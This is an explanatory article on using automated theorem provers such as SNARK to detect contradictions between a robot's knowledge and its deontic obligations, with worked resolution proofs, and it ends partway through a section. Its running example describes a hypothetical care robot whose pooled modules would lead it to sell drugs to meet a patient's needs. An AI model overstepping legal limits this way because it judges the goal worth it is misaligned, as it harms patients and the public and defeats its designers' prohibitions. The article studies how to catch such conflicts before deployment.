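# Using automated theorem provers to find contradictions between an autonomous agent's knowledge and its obligations

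## What the check is and where it came from

A care robot looks after a poor patient. One of its software modules obliges it to take care of the patient's needs, and another records that the patient needs money. The robot can earn money only by selling drugs, but its designers have forbidden it to do anything illegal.

Requiring a care robot to take care of a patient's needs is reasonable, and the patient really is short of money. The problem arises from combining the modules, so a person who reads each one separately will probably miss it. A computer can look for it if someone first writes down in formal logic what the robot takes to be true (its knowledge base) and what it must and must not do (its obligations and prohibitions). An automated theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, then tries to derive a contradiction from all those sentences together. If it finds one,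 the robot cannot fulfil all its duties in the world as its knowledge base describes it, and its builders can learn this before the robot acts.

The example comes from *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2015), a chapter by two researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. The longer version is a parable set in 2084. A hospital company buys a "deep-empathy" module from a start-up, and its chief robotics officer approves the module as harmless. A robot fitted with the module sees an old television drama in which a chemistry teacher with terminal cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. The robot's patient is dying and has a six-year-old daughter, so the module chooses the same plan. The version simplified for a theorem prover leaves out the television drama but keeps the goal of raising money.

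### First-order logic and proof by contradiction

Most general-purpose provers work on first-order logic. Its simplest sentences attach a property or a relation to named things, as in Needs(smith, money). The words "not", "and", "or" and "implies" join these into longer sentences, and two quantifiers, "for every x" (∀x) and "there is an x" (∃x), make general statements possible:

∀x (PoorPatient(x) → Needs(x, money))

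This means "every poor patient needs money". Propositional logic is a smaller system that treats each statement as a single unit, with no names or quantifiers inside it, and it is enough to express the care-robot example. The prover does not use the meanings of words in either system, so a rule about drugs does not apply to morphine unless someone has written down that morphine is a drug.

A set of premises *entails* a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every possible situation where all the premises are true. "Every poor patient needs money" and "Smith is a poor patient" entail "Smith needs money". They do not entail "Smith has a daughter", because both premises can be true when Smith has no daughter.

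A set of sentences is *consistent*, or satisfiable, if they are all true in at least one possible situation, which logicians call a model. For example, "the robot gives the patient money or medicine" and "the robot gives no money" are both true in a model where the robot gives medicine but no money. Adding "the robot gives no medicine" leaves no model, although any two of the three sentences are still consistent. The care robot's sentences are inconsistent in the same way, but there are a few more of them.

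Entailment and consistency are two ways of looking at one thing. Suppose the premises Γ entail X. Then no situation makes all of Γ true and X false, which is to say that Γ together with "not X" has no model. The reasoning also runs backwards, so:

Γ entails X if and only if Γ ∪ {¬X} is inconsistent.

Mathematicians often prove a statement by assuming its opposite and deriving a contradiction. Many provers work the same way. *A Guide to SNARK* (Stickel, Waldinger and Chaudhri, 2000), the tutorial for the prover that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used, starts with an example about family relations. The program receives three assertions: everyone's father is their parent, everyone's mother is their parent, and a parent of a parent is a grandparent. The user asks whether Carol has a grandparent. SNARK adds the sentence "nobody is Carol's grandparent" and, after three inferences, derives the symbol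 *false*, which means that the sentences contradict one another. The counterexample to the added sentence is Carol's father's father. The run took 0.19 seconds.

To check an agent, the user can either name a suspect conclusion ("the robot sells drugs") and ask whether the premises entail it, or name no conclusion and ask whether the premises alone entail *false*. The second option is attractive largely because the user does not have to guess what might go wrong.

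The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* lists three ways a search of this kind can end: the program finds a proof, detects that none exists, or runs out of resources. Better engineering makes the third outcome rarer but cannot eliminate it for first-order logic. Stickel and colleagues point out that when a complete prover runs longer than expected, there is in general no way to tell whether it will eventually find a proof.

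### Obligatory, forbidden, optional

First-order logic has no built-in word for "ought". Deontic logic supplies one. In the notation of the 2015 chapter, Ob(p) means that p is obligatory, and two further operators follow from it:

- Im(p), "p is impermissible", abbreviates Ob(¬p): it is obligatory that p not happen.
- Op(p), "p is optional", abbreviates ¬Ob(p) ∧ ¬Im(p): neither p nor its opposite is obligatory.

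The care robot is obligated to take care of needs, written Ob(take-care-of-needs), and illegal acts are impermissible for it, written Im(illegal-act). Humming while it works is presumably optional, or Op. Any action that is not impermissible is permissible, so permissible actions include both obligatory and optional ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces this scheme back to medieval thought, Islamic and European, and shows what it rests on. Every statement falls into exactly one of the three classes only if duties never conflict, that is, only if Ob(p) and Ob(¬p) never hold together. Standard deontic logic (SDL), the simplest modern system, makes that an axiom. It treats "obligatory" as "true in every ideal alternative to the actual situation", and since at least one such alternative always exists, no statement can be both true and false in all of them.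 SDL has well-known defects, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge, and they use it as a first approximation. (They also gloss the no-conflict axiom as saying that the negation of an obligatory thing is "optional". By their own definition this is a slip. The negation is forbidden.)

In SDL, then, a conflict between two duties is a contradiction, but a broken duty is not. "The robot ought to take care of the patient's needs" and "the robot does not take care of them" are consistent, since people and machines often fail to do what they ought to do. If the premises contain only duties and facts, the facts can violate the duties without the prover finding a contradiction. For the prover to detect these violations, the premises must also include the compliance assumption, which states that the agent carries out its obligations and respects its prohibitions.

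### Why one contradiction spoils everything

In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, a property logicians call explosion. People, by contrast, can hold two incompatible beliefs and still reason sensibly about other things.

The derivation takes two steps. Suppose a knowledge base contains both "the patient needs money" and "the patient does not need money", perhaps because two modules read different files. An "or" sentence is true as soon as one side is, so the first statement implies that the patient needs money *or* the robot is obliged to sell drugs. The second statement rules out the first side, so it follows that the robot is obliged to sell drugs. Replacing "obliged" with "forbidden" gives an equally valid proof that the robot is forbidden to sell them. The same steps work for any action, so every action can be proved both required and forbidden.

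If an agent may act only when it can prove that the action is permissible, an inconsistent knowledge base makes this rule useless as a safeguard, because the prover can then validly prove that every action is permissible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) describes the same hazard for databases. Computers often hold inconsistent information, because of typing errors or because the data come from several sources, and hidden contradictions can then produce spurious answers to queries. Paraconsistent logics block explosion by weakening the rules of inference, so that a contradiction about the patient's finances does not imply conclusions about unrelated matters. They are a serious alternative, and the entry recommends them because no general procedure is guaranteed to eliminate every inconsistency. The line of work described here keeps classical inference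 at its core and searches for the contradictions instead.

### From permissible actions to pooled modules

Logic-based machine ethics took shape in the mid-2000s. AAAI (2005), the American society for AI research, collected papers from a symposium on machine ethics. One of them, *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic*, was the forerunner of the Rensselaer work. Another, *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), drew on Kant for its approach to consistency. On one reading of his categorical imperative, a machine could classify its possible actions as forbidden, permissible or obligatory by testing whether the maxim behind each one is consistent.

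A year later, *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) stated the idea more fully. It proposed that robots should perform only actions that are provably permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. People select an ethical code, which may be utilitarian, Kantian or anything else they can state clearly. They translate it into logic, add general truths about time and action and local facts such as the hospital's floor plan, and give all of this to a reasoning program. When the program cannot reach a result, the robot stops and human overseers resolve the question.

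Their demonstration concerned two robots on night duty in an intensive care unit. One could switch off a patient's life support to free organs for five people on waiting lists. The other could delay a costly painkiller to save the hospital money. They wrote down four candidate codes and checked whether each provably led to the best outcome, in which life support stayed on and the painkiller was delivered. Only the code that prohibited both harmful actions passed. This result was unsurprising, and the proof also assumed that the robots meet their stringent obligations. But the demonstration showed that a machine could carry out the routine logical work.

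SDL also cannot express who has a duty, when they have it, or what they believe. Plain first-order logic handles agents and times well but beliefs badly. Suppose a robot believes that the patient in bed 4 is poor, but doesn't know that this patient is the hospital's founder. First-order logic allows one name for a person to be replaced with another, so it would follow that the robot believes the founder is poor. *The Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus*, a page by the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Laboratory, says that such substitutions lead to unsound conclusions or outright inconsistency, and that more elaborate first-order encodings all seem to fail as well. The lab's deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) instead extends an existing first-order theory of events and their effects with operators for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation, each tied to an agent and a moment. Govindarajulu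 and Bringsjord's *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), for example, uses K(a, t, φ) to mean that agent a knows φ at time t. Their prover for this language, ShadowProver, passes the first-order part of the work to SNARK.

In the 2015 chapter, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord returned to the simpler logic to make a point about architecture. They criticise checking modules one at a time and cite the 2006 method as an example. They propose instead an "ethical substrate", a layer in the robot's operating system between the sensors and motors below and the higher-level software above. It pools the knowledge bases and declared duties of every module with the robot's own and checks whether the combined set is contradictory. SNARK found the inconsistency in the care robot's pooled set, even though both modules pass the local check.

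This is thin evidence. The example has nine short statements, without quantifiers or beliefs, and a patient reader could work through it on paper. The authors also say that their laboratory had no access to healthcare or military robots at the operating-system level, so nobody had installed the substrate where they argue it must go. The run does show that the pooled check can catch a conflict that local checks miss.

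### SNARK

SNARK stands for SRI's New Automated Reasoning Kit. Mark Stickel of the research institute SRI International wrote it in Common Lisp. It proves theorems in first-order logic with equality, mainly by resolution, a rule that combines two sentences by removing a part that one asserts and the other denies.

According to Stickel and colleagues, SNARK was meant for artificial intelligence and software engineering, particularly for work with large sets of assertions. An SRI project used it to answer questions from large knowledge bases, and it was the core of NASA's Amphion, a system that assembled planetary astronomy programs from existing components. Users can tune its search strategy and add special-purpose procedures, which helps explain why a laboratory with its own unusual logic would want to build on it for robot ethics, a use it wasn't designed for.

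SNARK is old software, and Stickel's home page for it, *SNARK* (2002), describes it as "largely unfinished, undocumented, and unsupported". The Rensselaer group keeps a modified copy of a version from August 2012, published as the RAIR Lab's *snark*. Lisp programmers can still install SNARK through the *snark* package (2025), in which some broken links to SRI's site have been replaced. Any sound first-order prover could take SNARK's place in the method. In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues named Vampire as the prover they found most useful. They also criticized resolution, whose proofs they called "generally impenetrable to human beings". Nine years later, two of the lab's researchers nevertheless published a resolution prover's output as their evidence.

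### Neither testing nor program verification

Engineers have long gained confidence in machines by testing them, for example by running a robot through a thousand shifts and watching what it does. Bringsjord and colleagues object that a robot can pass every trial and still fail the next one. A thousand shifts with solvent patients would reveal nothing wrong with the care robot. The logical check covers every situation that its premises allow, including ones that no tester thought to stage. But testing exercises the actual robot, including its sensors and bugs, which the check does not examine.

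The consistency check examines a description of a module, whereas program verification examines the code itself and proves mathematically that it meets its specification. Researchers have verified the kernel of an operating system this way, a success that partly inspired the ethical substrate. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that a module may run on neural networks or "throwing darts at a wall", so long as it comes with a list of what it knows and what it declares obligatory, optional and forbidden. This makes the check easy to apply to almost anything, but it also means that a module with a false description can pass.

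Either kind of proof can succeed when the other fails. A programmer could verify every line of the care robot's code, and the robot would still carry out contradictory instructions. Or the instructions could be flawless and the code could fail to follow them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also want to verify the substrate itself, which they list as future work. They expected this to be hard, mainly because so few people are trained to do it.

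## Choosing the premises and the question

Someone has to choose which sentences to give the prover, and what to ask about them, before it can find anything wrong with the care robot. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord offer a workable scheme for both choices, but one of their formulas does not mean what they take it to mean, and their printed example contains a stray premise that defeats its purpose. The scheme still works once these mistakes are corrected, and the corrections make it much clearer what a contradiction in the pool of premises establishes.

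### What the modules and the robot declare

In the 2015 scheme every module M comes with four lists:

⟨M_OB, M_OP, M_IM, KB_M⟩

M_OB contains the states that the module classifies as obligatory, M_OP the optional ones and M_IM the forbidden ones. KB_M is the module's knowledge base, which also covers what the module can do. Actions count as states, so "sell-drug" stands for any situation in which the robot sells drugs. The module's maker may supply the lists, or a program may construct them.

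The robot has a knowledge base about the external world, KB_Robot. If it has an ethical substrate, it also has its own duties and permissions, R_OB, R_OP and R_IM. A general ban on illegal acts belongs in the substrate, because the start-up that sells an empathy module has neither the expertise nor a business reason to think about drug law. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019) describes a similar division, in which modules can be added to or removed from a base layer that nobody can remove or modify. That layer is a sensible place for a prohibition, since anyone who can delete the rule can also prevent the prover from finding a contradiction with it.

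### The local check and the pooled check

For the local check, take an action s that a module requires and an action p that it forbids. The formula is:

KB_Robot ∪ KB_M ∪ M_OB ∪ M_OP ∪ M_IM ⊢ s → Ob(p)

The sign ∪ merges the lists, and ⊢ means that the premises on its left prove the sentence on its right. So the formula holds if the module's lists and the robot's facts imply that carrying out the required action would make the forbidden one obligatory. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say this is equivalent to asking whether the same premises prove ⊥, the usual symbol for a contradiction.

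The pooled check puts in everything, for modules M, N and however many others there are:

KB_Robot ∪ R_OB ∪ R_OP ∪ R_IM ∪ KB_M ∪ M_OB ∪ M_OP ∪ M_IM ∪ KB_N ∪ N_OB ∪ N_OP ∪ N_IM ∪ … ⊢ ⊥

Unlike the local check, it combines the modules with one another and includes the robot's own duties and prohibitions. These two differences are easy to confuse, and the care-robot example does not separate them.

### The care robot's premises

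The example has two modules, COLT for empathy and GEN for gathering general information about the world. The table lists the nine statements and the owner the chapter assigns to each. It shortens "take-care-of-needs" to "take-care".

| Statement | In words | Owner in the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Ob(take-care) | The robot must take care of the patient's needs | COLT's obligations |
| needs-money | The patient needs money | GEN's knowledge base |
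| ¬other-legal-activity | The robot does no other legal activity | GEN's knowledge base |
| take-care | The robot takes care of the patient's needs | Robot's knowledge base |
| (take-care ∧ needs-money) → give-money | Taking care of a patient who needs money means giving money | Robot's knowledge base |
| give-money → have-money | To give money, the robot must have it | Robot's knowledge base |
| have-money → (sell-drug ∨ other-legal-activity) | The money comes from selling drugs or from other legal activity | Robot's knowledge base |
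| sell-drug → illegal-act | Selling drugs is illegal | Robot's knowledge base |
| Im(illegal-act) | Illegal acts are forbidden | The designers' prohibition |

"Other legal activity" presumably means paid work, since the robot does a lot of nursing, which is legal. The authors add in a footnote that forbidding a robot to do anything illegal "may not always be proper".

### The compliance assumption

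The claimed equivalence fails in standard deontic logic (SDL). Suppose the premises contain Ob(s) and Im(p) and imply s → Ob(p). SDL does not allow p to be both forbidden and obligatory, so Im(p) gives ¬Ob(p), and therefore s is false. To derive a contradiction, the prover would also need s to be true, but Ob(s) only states that s *ought* to be true.

A model makes the gap visible. Let the robot do neither s nor p, and let there be one ideal alternative to this situation, in which it does s and still avoids p. Then s is obligatory and p is forbidden, because SDL reads both off the ideal alternative. The sentence s → Ob(p) is true as well, because an "if" sentence with a false first half counts as true. All the premises hold together, and the robot has merely neglected its duty. (The converse does hold, but cheaply: contradictory premises prove every sentence, including s → Ob(p).)

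Another rule in the chapter does not close the gap. If p → q is a theorem, then so is Ob(p) → Ob(q). A theorem is true in every situation, but the premise that the robot's money comes from drugs or legal work is a fact about one robot, so the rule does not apply to it. The chapter glosses the arrow as "causes", which may wrongly suggest that COLT's duty passes along the chain of premises until selling drugs becomes obligatory.

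The engineer must still add the compliance assumption, which consists of the sentence s for every Ob(s) in the pool and ¬p for every Im(p). These sentences do not follow in SDL, because it allows obligations to be violated. Even the weaker principle that obligations *ought* to be fulfilled is not a theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* proves this with three situations, i, j and k. The only ideal alternative to i is j, and the only ideal alternative to j is k. If p is true at k and false at j, then p is an unfulfilled obligation at j, so the principle fails at i.

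So the engineer adds compliance as a supposition. Write F for all the facts in the pool, general ones included, and d₁, …, dₙ for the duties as plain sentences. The check is now:

F ∪ {d₁, …, dₙ} ⊢ ⊥

This holds exactly when F ⊢ ¬d₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬dₙ, meaning that no situation compatible with the facts satisfies every duty. For the care robot, the conclusion is that it either fails to take care of the patient or acts illegally.

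The logic doesn't determine which of these to choose. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that the situation "would eventually lead to R [the robot] selling drugs", but this follows only if we also assume that the robot puts COLT's duty ahead of the law. A robot with the opposite priority would obey the law and leave the patient short of money.

An alarm also doesn't show that one of the duties was never a real duty. The encyclopedia's supplement discusses a person who owes a friend ten dollars tonight and has just gambled away his last dime. He can't pay, but he still owes the money. The supplement reports the logician Thomason's suggestion to separate deliberating about what to do from judging what someone has done. The unpayable debt is useless as a guide to what he should do tonight, but it is still a fair basis for blame. The compliance assumption suits deliberation, where the robot needs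 a set of duties that it can carry out together.

An engineer should also run the prover on the facts F alone before adding any duties. If the prover finds a contradiction at this stage, it comes from the facts and not from the agent's duties.

### Repairing the example

As printed, take-care appears both as COLT's obligation and as a plain fact in the robot's own knowledge base. Because of the plain fact, the sentences are still contradictory without COLT once the compliance assumption turns the prohibition into ¬illegal-act. The hospital company would therefore get the same alarm without the start-up's empathy module.

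The stray fact also undermines the comparison between the two checks. Both modules pass the local check, as the authors report. COLT passes because its premises do not include needs-money. GEN's two facts, together with the robot's own knowledge base, already prove illegal-act, so GEN passes only because the local formula leaves out the robot's prohibition. If the formula included it, the check on GEN alone would find the contradiction without pooling the modules. The printed example therefore shows that the check should include a robot's general rules, which is true but much less interesting than what the authors set out to show.

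A charitable reading is that the stray fact is COLT's duty with compliance already assumed, filed under the wrong owner. The repair follows from this: take the fact out of the robot's knowledge base and let take-care enter only through COLT's obligation and the compliance assumption. The pool then consists of eight plain sentences. COLT supplies take-care, the designers supply ¬illegal-act, GEN supplies its two facts and the robot supplies its four general rules. A resolution prover can still refute the set, and now COLT, GEN and the prohibition all contribute. Removing any of them leaves the rest consistent, as these models show:

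| | COLT removed | GEN removed | Prohibition removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| take-care | false | true | true |
| needs-money | true | false | true |
| give-money | false | false | true |
| have-money | false | false | true |
| sell-drug | false | false | true |
| other-legal-activity | false | false | false |
| illegal-act | false | false | true |

Without COLT, the robot can leave the patient without the money he needs and break no rule. Without GEN, the remaining premises don't imply that the patient is poor, so there is a model in which the robot takes care of a patient with enough money. Dropping only ¬other-legal-activity would also remove the contradiction, because the robot could then earn the money legally. Without the prohibition, the robot can sell drugs without breaking any of its rules.

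In the same table, the model for "COLT removed" satisfies GEN's facts, the robot's rules and the prohibition, so GEN now passes a local check even with the prohibition included. The model for "GEN removed" shows the same for COLT. The contradiction appears only when both modules are in the pool, as intended.

All three models are consistent, but in one a patient is neglected and in another a robot deals drugs. Whoever restores consistency still has to check what the remaining rules permit.

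### A harmless alarm

COLT and GEN declare nothing optional, so the example does not test the optional lists. In a larger robot, these lists could easily produce false alarms.

Suppose a companionship module lists playing music as optional, while a therapy module requires music every afternoon. By the definition of "optional", the companionship module contributes ¬Ob(music), while the therapy module contributes Ob(music). The pool is therefore contradictory, even though the robot can comply with both modules by playing the music.

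The word "optional" changes meaning when the modules' entries are pooled. The companionship module's author meant that this module has no rule about music, but in the pooled formula the entry means that music is not obligatory at all. The resulting contradiction is a serious problem because a prover that stops at the first proof may return it and never find the one about the drugs.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the optional lists when testing whether the duties can be met together. An optional state requires nothing, so the compliance assumption adds no sentence for it. Another remedy is to keep the duties under a modal operator labelled with the module's name. But an "optional" entry is sometimes meant as a guarantee. If the designers want the robot to remain free to refuse an order, a module that makes obedience obligatory removes that freedom, and someone should be told. The designers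 would do better to write such a guarantee as an explicit limit on what modules may require.

### Which question to ask, and when

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want the substrate to vet plans and actions and to certify every change to the robot's modules. No single formula works well for all these checks. In the table, F again stands for the facts, D for all the duties as plain sentences, and d and e for two particular duties.

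| Question | Formula | Best time to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Is the pool contradictory? | F ∪ D ⊢ ⊥ | When someone installs, updates or removes a module |
| Do duties d and e conflict? | F ∪ {d, e} ⊢ ⊥ | When the robot makes or revises a plan |
| Does action A lead to a forbidden conclusion p? | F ∪ {A} ⊢ p | Just before the robot acts |

Asking whether the pool is contradictory suits installation, when nobody yet has a particular action to test. But the check can miss conflicts that depend on facts learned later. GEN learns on the ward that the patient needs money. If the hospital installs COLT before that patient arrives, needs-money is not yet in the pool, so the pool is consistent and COLT gets its certificate. The conflict arises later, when the patient arrives and needs-money is added to the pool.

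A better question at installation is whether any possible situation makes it impossible to meet all the duties. For the care robot, this means leaving GEN's two facts open and trying every combination. Only one of the four combinations is a problem, the one where the patient needs money and the robot has no legal way to earn it. An engineer can then decide in advance what the robot should do about poor patients.

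Recent work on rules for robots takes this approach and also accounts for time. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for checking social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules. The rules have the form "when this happens, then do that", with optional deadlines and "unless" clauses. In one example, an assistive robot must call the emergency services within 300 seconds of a smoke alarm. Another rule forbids it from calling them for a person lying on the floor who has not consented. Each rule is sensible, but they conflict if the alarm goes off while that person is on the floor.

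*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) defines a rule as being in "situational conflict" if some history triggers it and breaks no rule so far, but has no continuation that satisfies all the rules. Requiring that no rule has been broken so far limits the search to conflicts that a robot could encounter while following the rules. In one of the paper's cases, a robot has 30 minutes left to open the curtains when another rule forbids it from opening them for the next 30 minutes.

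The 2015 check, by contrast, uses the current facts. Which version should count as "consistent" is partly a philosophical question. One of the problems in *Ten Philosophical Problems in Deontic Logic* (Hansen, Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2007) is when a set of norms is coherent.

Some evidence suggests that people who write such rules need the help. Kolyakov and colleagues asked eight participants, including a lawyer, an ethicist, a doctor and two engineers, to write rules for systems whose capabilities they described. The participants wrote 233 rules, and the tool identified 40 problems in them. These problems include redundant rules and other defects as well as conflicts, so the figure is not a rate of ethical contradictions.

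Once a robot is at work, its planner has to identify which duties it must choose between, not just detect a contradiction somewhere in the pool. It can do this by testing particular duties against the current facts. In an example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a system is tracking a patient's vital signs outdoors when a new consent profile takes effect that no longer allows this. If the system continues, it violates the patient's consent, and if it stops, it fails to monitor the patient, so the controller has no compliant option. LEGOS-SLEEC identified the two rules responsible before deployment, but a planner on a live robot would face the same choice whenever consent changed during a task.

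Testing each duty alone before testing pairs helps distinguish one impossible duty from two conflicting duties. SDL does not distinguish them, because in it "p is obligatory and so is not-p" is equivalent to "a contradiction is obligatory". The distinction is easy to make with plain sentences. The facts about the care robot are consistent with take-care alone and with ¬illegal-act alone, but not with both together, so the two duties conflict. If the robot's arm were broken and it could not take care of anyone, take-care alone would be inconsistent with the facts.

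Testing duties in pairs can also miss contradictions. Suppose a robot must make three rounds of the ward tonight but has only enough charge for two. It can fulfil any two of these duties, so every pairwise test passes, while the pooled test fails. Pairwise tests can therefore help locate contradictions, but they cannot replace the pooled test.

Just before the robot acts, it is most useful to check a single proposed action. The engineer adds the action to the facts and asks whether a forbidden conclusion follows. This check doesn't need the compliance assumption, because the action is already stated as a plain sentence. The proof takes one rule for sell-drug and more for give-money, where it also depends on GEN's report that the robot has no legal work. If the robot had a legal income, the same gift would pass the check. The facts must again be consistent, because otherwise every action leads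 to every forbidden conclusion and the robot can do nothing.

This question misses omissions. A robot that stands idle in the corridor never proposes a forbidden action, but its patient goes without care. To catch this, the engineer must also ask whether the facts and the proposed action prove that the robot will fail in some duty. This second check should rule out "Stay in the corridor all night" if the knowledge base states that nobody can look after a patient from the corridor.

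The check on a single action also flags an action only if it is illegal in every case, so one that merely *might* be illegal passes. Kolyakov and colleagues include a test for behaviour that is permitted but undesirable. The user describes an undesirable behaviour, and the tool searches for a situation in which it occurs although the system obeys every rule. In a footnote to their parable, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine COLT inventing a new drug, just as addictive as methamphetamine, that no law yet covers. If that drug is added to the list of ways to earn money, the care robot's pool becomes consistent, because no duties conflict and selling the drug leads to no forbidden conclusion. The test would find this behaviour, but only if somebody had written down that selling addictive drugs is undesirable even when it is legal.

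## Finding the contradiction with a resolution prover

Under the compliance assumption, the care robot's pool consists of eight plain sentences that cannot all be true. A resolution prover can show this by applying a single rule of inference several times, but the sentences must first be in a uniform format.

### Clauses and the seven steps

That shape is the clause, a list of statements or negated statements joined by "or". Most of the robot's rules are "if" sentences, and "if A then B" means the same as "not A, or B". Likewise "not both A and B" means "not A, or not B". Together these turn the rule about giving money to a patient who needs it into:

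¬take-care ∨ ¬needs-money ∨ give-money

A plain fact such as needs-money is already a clause with one member. SNARK does the conversion by default.

Resolution takes one clause containing a statement P and another containing ¬P, removes P and ¬P, and joins whatever is left. From P ∨ R and ¬P ∨ Q it derives Q ∨ R. If P is true, Q must be true for the second clause to hold, and if P is false, R must be true for the first to hold, so Q or R is true either way. If the two clauses are just P and ¬P, nothing is left and the result is the empty clause, which is false in every situation.

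| Line | Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | take-care | COLT's duty |
| 2 | needs-money | GEN |
| 3 | ¬other-legal-activity | GEN |
| 4 | ¬take-care ∨ ¬needs-money ∨ give-money | Robot |
| 5 | ¬give-money ∨ have-money | Robot |
| 6 | ¬have-money ∨ sell-drug ∨ other-legal-activity | Robot |
| 7 | ¬sell-drug ∨ illegal-act | Robot |
| 8 | ¬illegal-act | The designers' prohibition |
| 9 | ¬needs-money ∨ give-money | Lines 1 and 4 |
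| 10 | give-money | Lines 2 and 9 |
| 11 | have-money | Lines 5 and 10 |
| 12 | sell-drug ∨ other-legal-activity | Lines 6 and 11 |
| 13 | sell-drug | Lines 3 and 12 |
| 14 | illegal-act | Lines 7 and 13 |
| 15 | (empty) | Lines 8 and 14 |

This proof follows the robot's plan forwards, from the duty to the crime. A prover could also work backwards from the prohibition. If the robot does nothing illegal, it doesn't sell drugs, so it has no money, so it can't give any away, so it can't care for a patient who needs money. This also takes seven steps, because the proof has to use all eight clauses and each step merges two into one.

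### Rules about any patient

The eight sentences concern one robot and one patient. A hospital would want to write its rules once for everybody, which takes variables:

∀r ∀p (Cares(r, p) ∧ NeedsMoney(p) → GivesMoney(r, p))

In clause form, this is ¬Cares(r, p) ∨ ¬NeedsMoney(p) ∨ GivesMoney(r, p). The clause needs no explicit quantifiers because provers treat every variable in a clause as universally quantified.

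Suppose the pool also contains Cares(robot7, smith). This isn't literally the same statement as Cares(r, p), so the two cannot cancel yet. The prover looks for a substitution that makes them identical, a process called unification, and finds r = robot7 and p = smith. It applies the substitution to the whole clause and derives:

¬NeedsMoney(smith) ∨ GivesMoney(robot7, smith)

If GEN has reported only that Jones needs money, the derivation stops here, because no substitution turns one name into another. Unification also leaves variables in place where it can. If COLT's duty were Cares(robot7, q), meaning that robot7 cares for every patient, one resolution step would give a conclusion about every patient on the ward.

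"There is" takes more work. Here is a rule that every gift of money comes from some paid activity:

∀r ∀p (GivesMoney(r, p) → ∃a (Does(r, a) ∧ Paid(a)))

Clauses have no way to write ∃, so the prover invents a name for the activity. The activity may differ from one robot and patient to another, so the name has to be a function of both, say source(r, p). The rule then becomes two clauses:

¬GivesMoney(r, p) ∨ Does(r, source(r, p))
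¬GivesMoney(r, p) ∨ Paid(source(r, p))

Logicians call this step skolemization, after Thoralf Skolem. If we used a constant s instead of the function, the clauses would wrongly mean that a single activity pays for every gift in the hospital. The new clauses don't mean quite the same as the old rule, but Stickel and colleagues state that the skolemized set is contradictory exactly when the original set is.

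A "not" reverses the treatment of the quantifiers in its scope. "There is no illegal act that the robot does" contains ∃, yet it becomes ¬Does(r, a) ∨ ¬Illegal(a) with an ordinary variable a. Using a new constant instead would turn a ban on all illegal acts into a ban on one unnamed act. SNARK handles this automatically, but the mistake is easy to make when writing clauses by hand.

Function symbols can nest, so a prover may keep deriving new facts forever. For example, given the rule that every helper has a supervisor who is also a helper, it can derive facts about robot7's supervisor, the supervisor's supervisor, and so on.

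### How the search works

Provers of this kind usually keep one list of processed clauses and another of waiting clauses. In each round, the prover takes a waiting clause, called the given clause, and makes every permitted inference between it and the processed clauses. It adds the results to the waiting list, which SNARK calls the agenda. The loop ends when the prover derives the empty clause or runs out of waiting clauses.

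Most of the clauses an unrestricted search produces are useless. The care robot's eight clauses yield 43 new ones by resolution, and the proof above needs only seven. One of the useless ones is "if the robot gives money, it sells drugs or does other legal work", which is true but helps the prover no more than the shorter clauses do. These extra clauses hardly matter with eight premises, but with thousands they can keep the check from finishing.

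It helps to delete redundant clauses. Once the prover has give-money, it can delete ¬needs-money ∨ give-money, because the shorter clause implies (or "subsumes") the longer one. SNARK also turns a one-member clause such as needs-money into a rewrite rule, which replaces needs-money with "true" wherever it occurs. Users can also write their own rewrite rules. When Stickel and colleagues did this for a proof that cousins share a grandparent, the proof took a quarter of the time. But a badly chosen rule can prevent the prover from finding valid proofs, and a rule that swaps the two sides of a symmetric relation will run forever.

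#### Duties as the set of support

The set of support is a group of clauses chosen by the user. Each inference must use at least one clause from the set, and the prover adds each new clause to it. The prover therefore never combines two facts from outside the set.

The duties are the natural choice for the set of support when a prover checks an agent. A robot's knowledge base may contain floor plans, drug registers and visiting hours, which have many consequences unrelated to its duties. If the facts are consistent, any contradiction in the pool must involve at least one duty, so the prover can still find it when it starts from the duties. In the care-robot example, putting both duties in the set of support cuts the number of possible new clauses from 43 to 25, and using only the prohibition cuts it to 13. The saving can be larger on less tidy problems. On a riddle about family relations,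 Stickel and colleagues report 50 formulas on the agenda instead of 218, in less than half the time.

The strategy fails if the facts contradict each other. Suppose two hospital files conflict, so that the pool contains both needs-money and ¬needs-money, and the robot's only duty is to charge its battery. Because the files don't mention the battery, the prover has no clause to resolve with the duty. The agenda empties, and the prover misses the contradiction between the files.

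This is another reason to test the facts alone first, with every clause in the set of support. If that run finishes and shows that the facts are consistent, the engineer can safely restrict the next run's set of support to the duties. If the first run times out, finding no contradiction in the second is weaker evidence that the facts and duties are consistent.

#### Orderings

A prover can also rank the statements and resolve only on the highest-ranked member of each clause. This stops it from deriving the same result in several ways. In the cousins problem, SNARK may generate more than a thousand formulas without a ranking. With "cousin" ranked above "sibling" and "sibling" above "parent", it generated fewer than a hundred and took about a twentieth of the time.

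Stickel and colleagues warn that strategies that are safe separately can miss proofs when combined. In the care robot example, suppose the engineer ranks sell-drug above illegal-act and puts only the prohibition in the set of support. The prohibition can resolve only with line 7, on illegal-act, but the ranking allows line 7 to resolve only on sell-drug. A prover that relies on resolution alone would stop without making any inferences and report that it found no contradiction. Anyone who treats that result as proof of safety should therefore know which strategies the prover used.

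#### Equality

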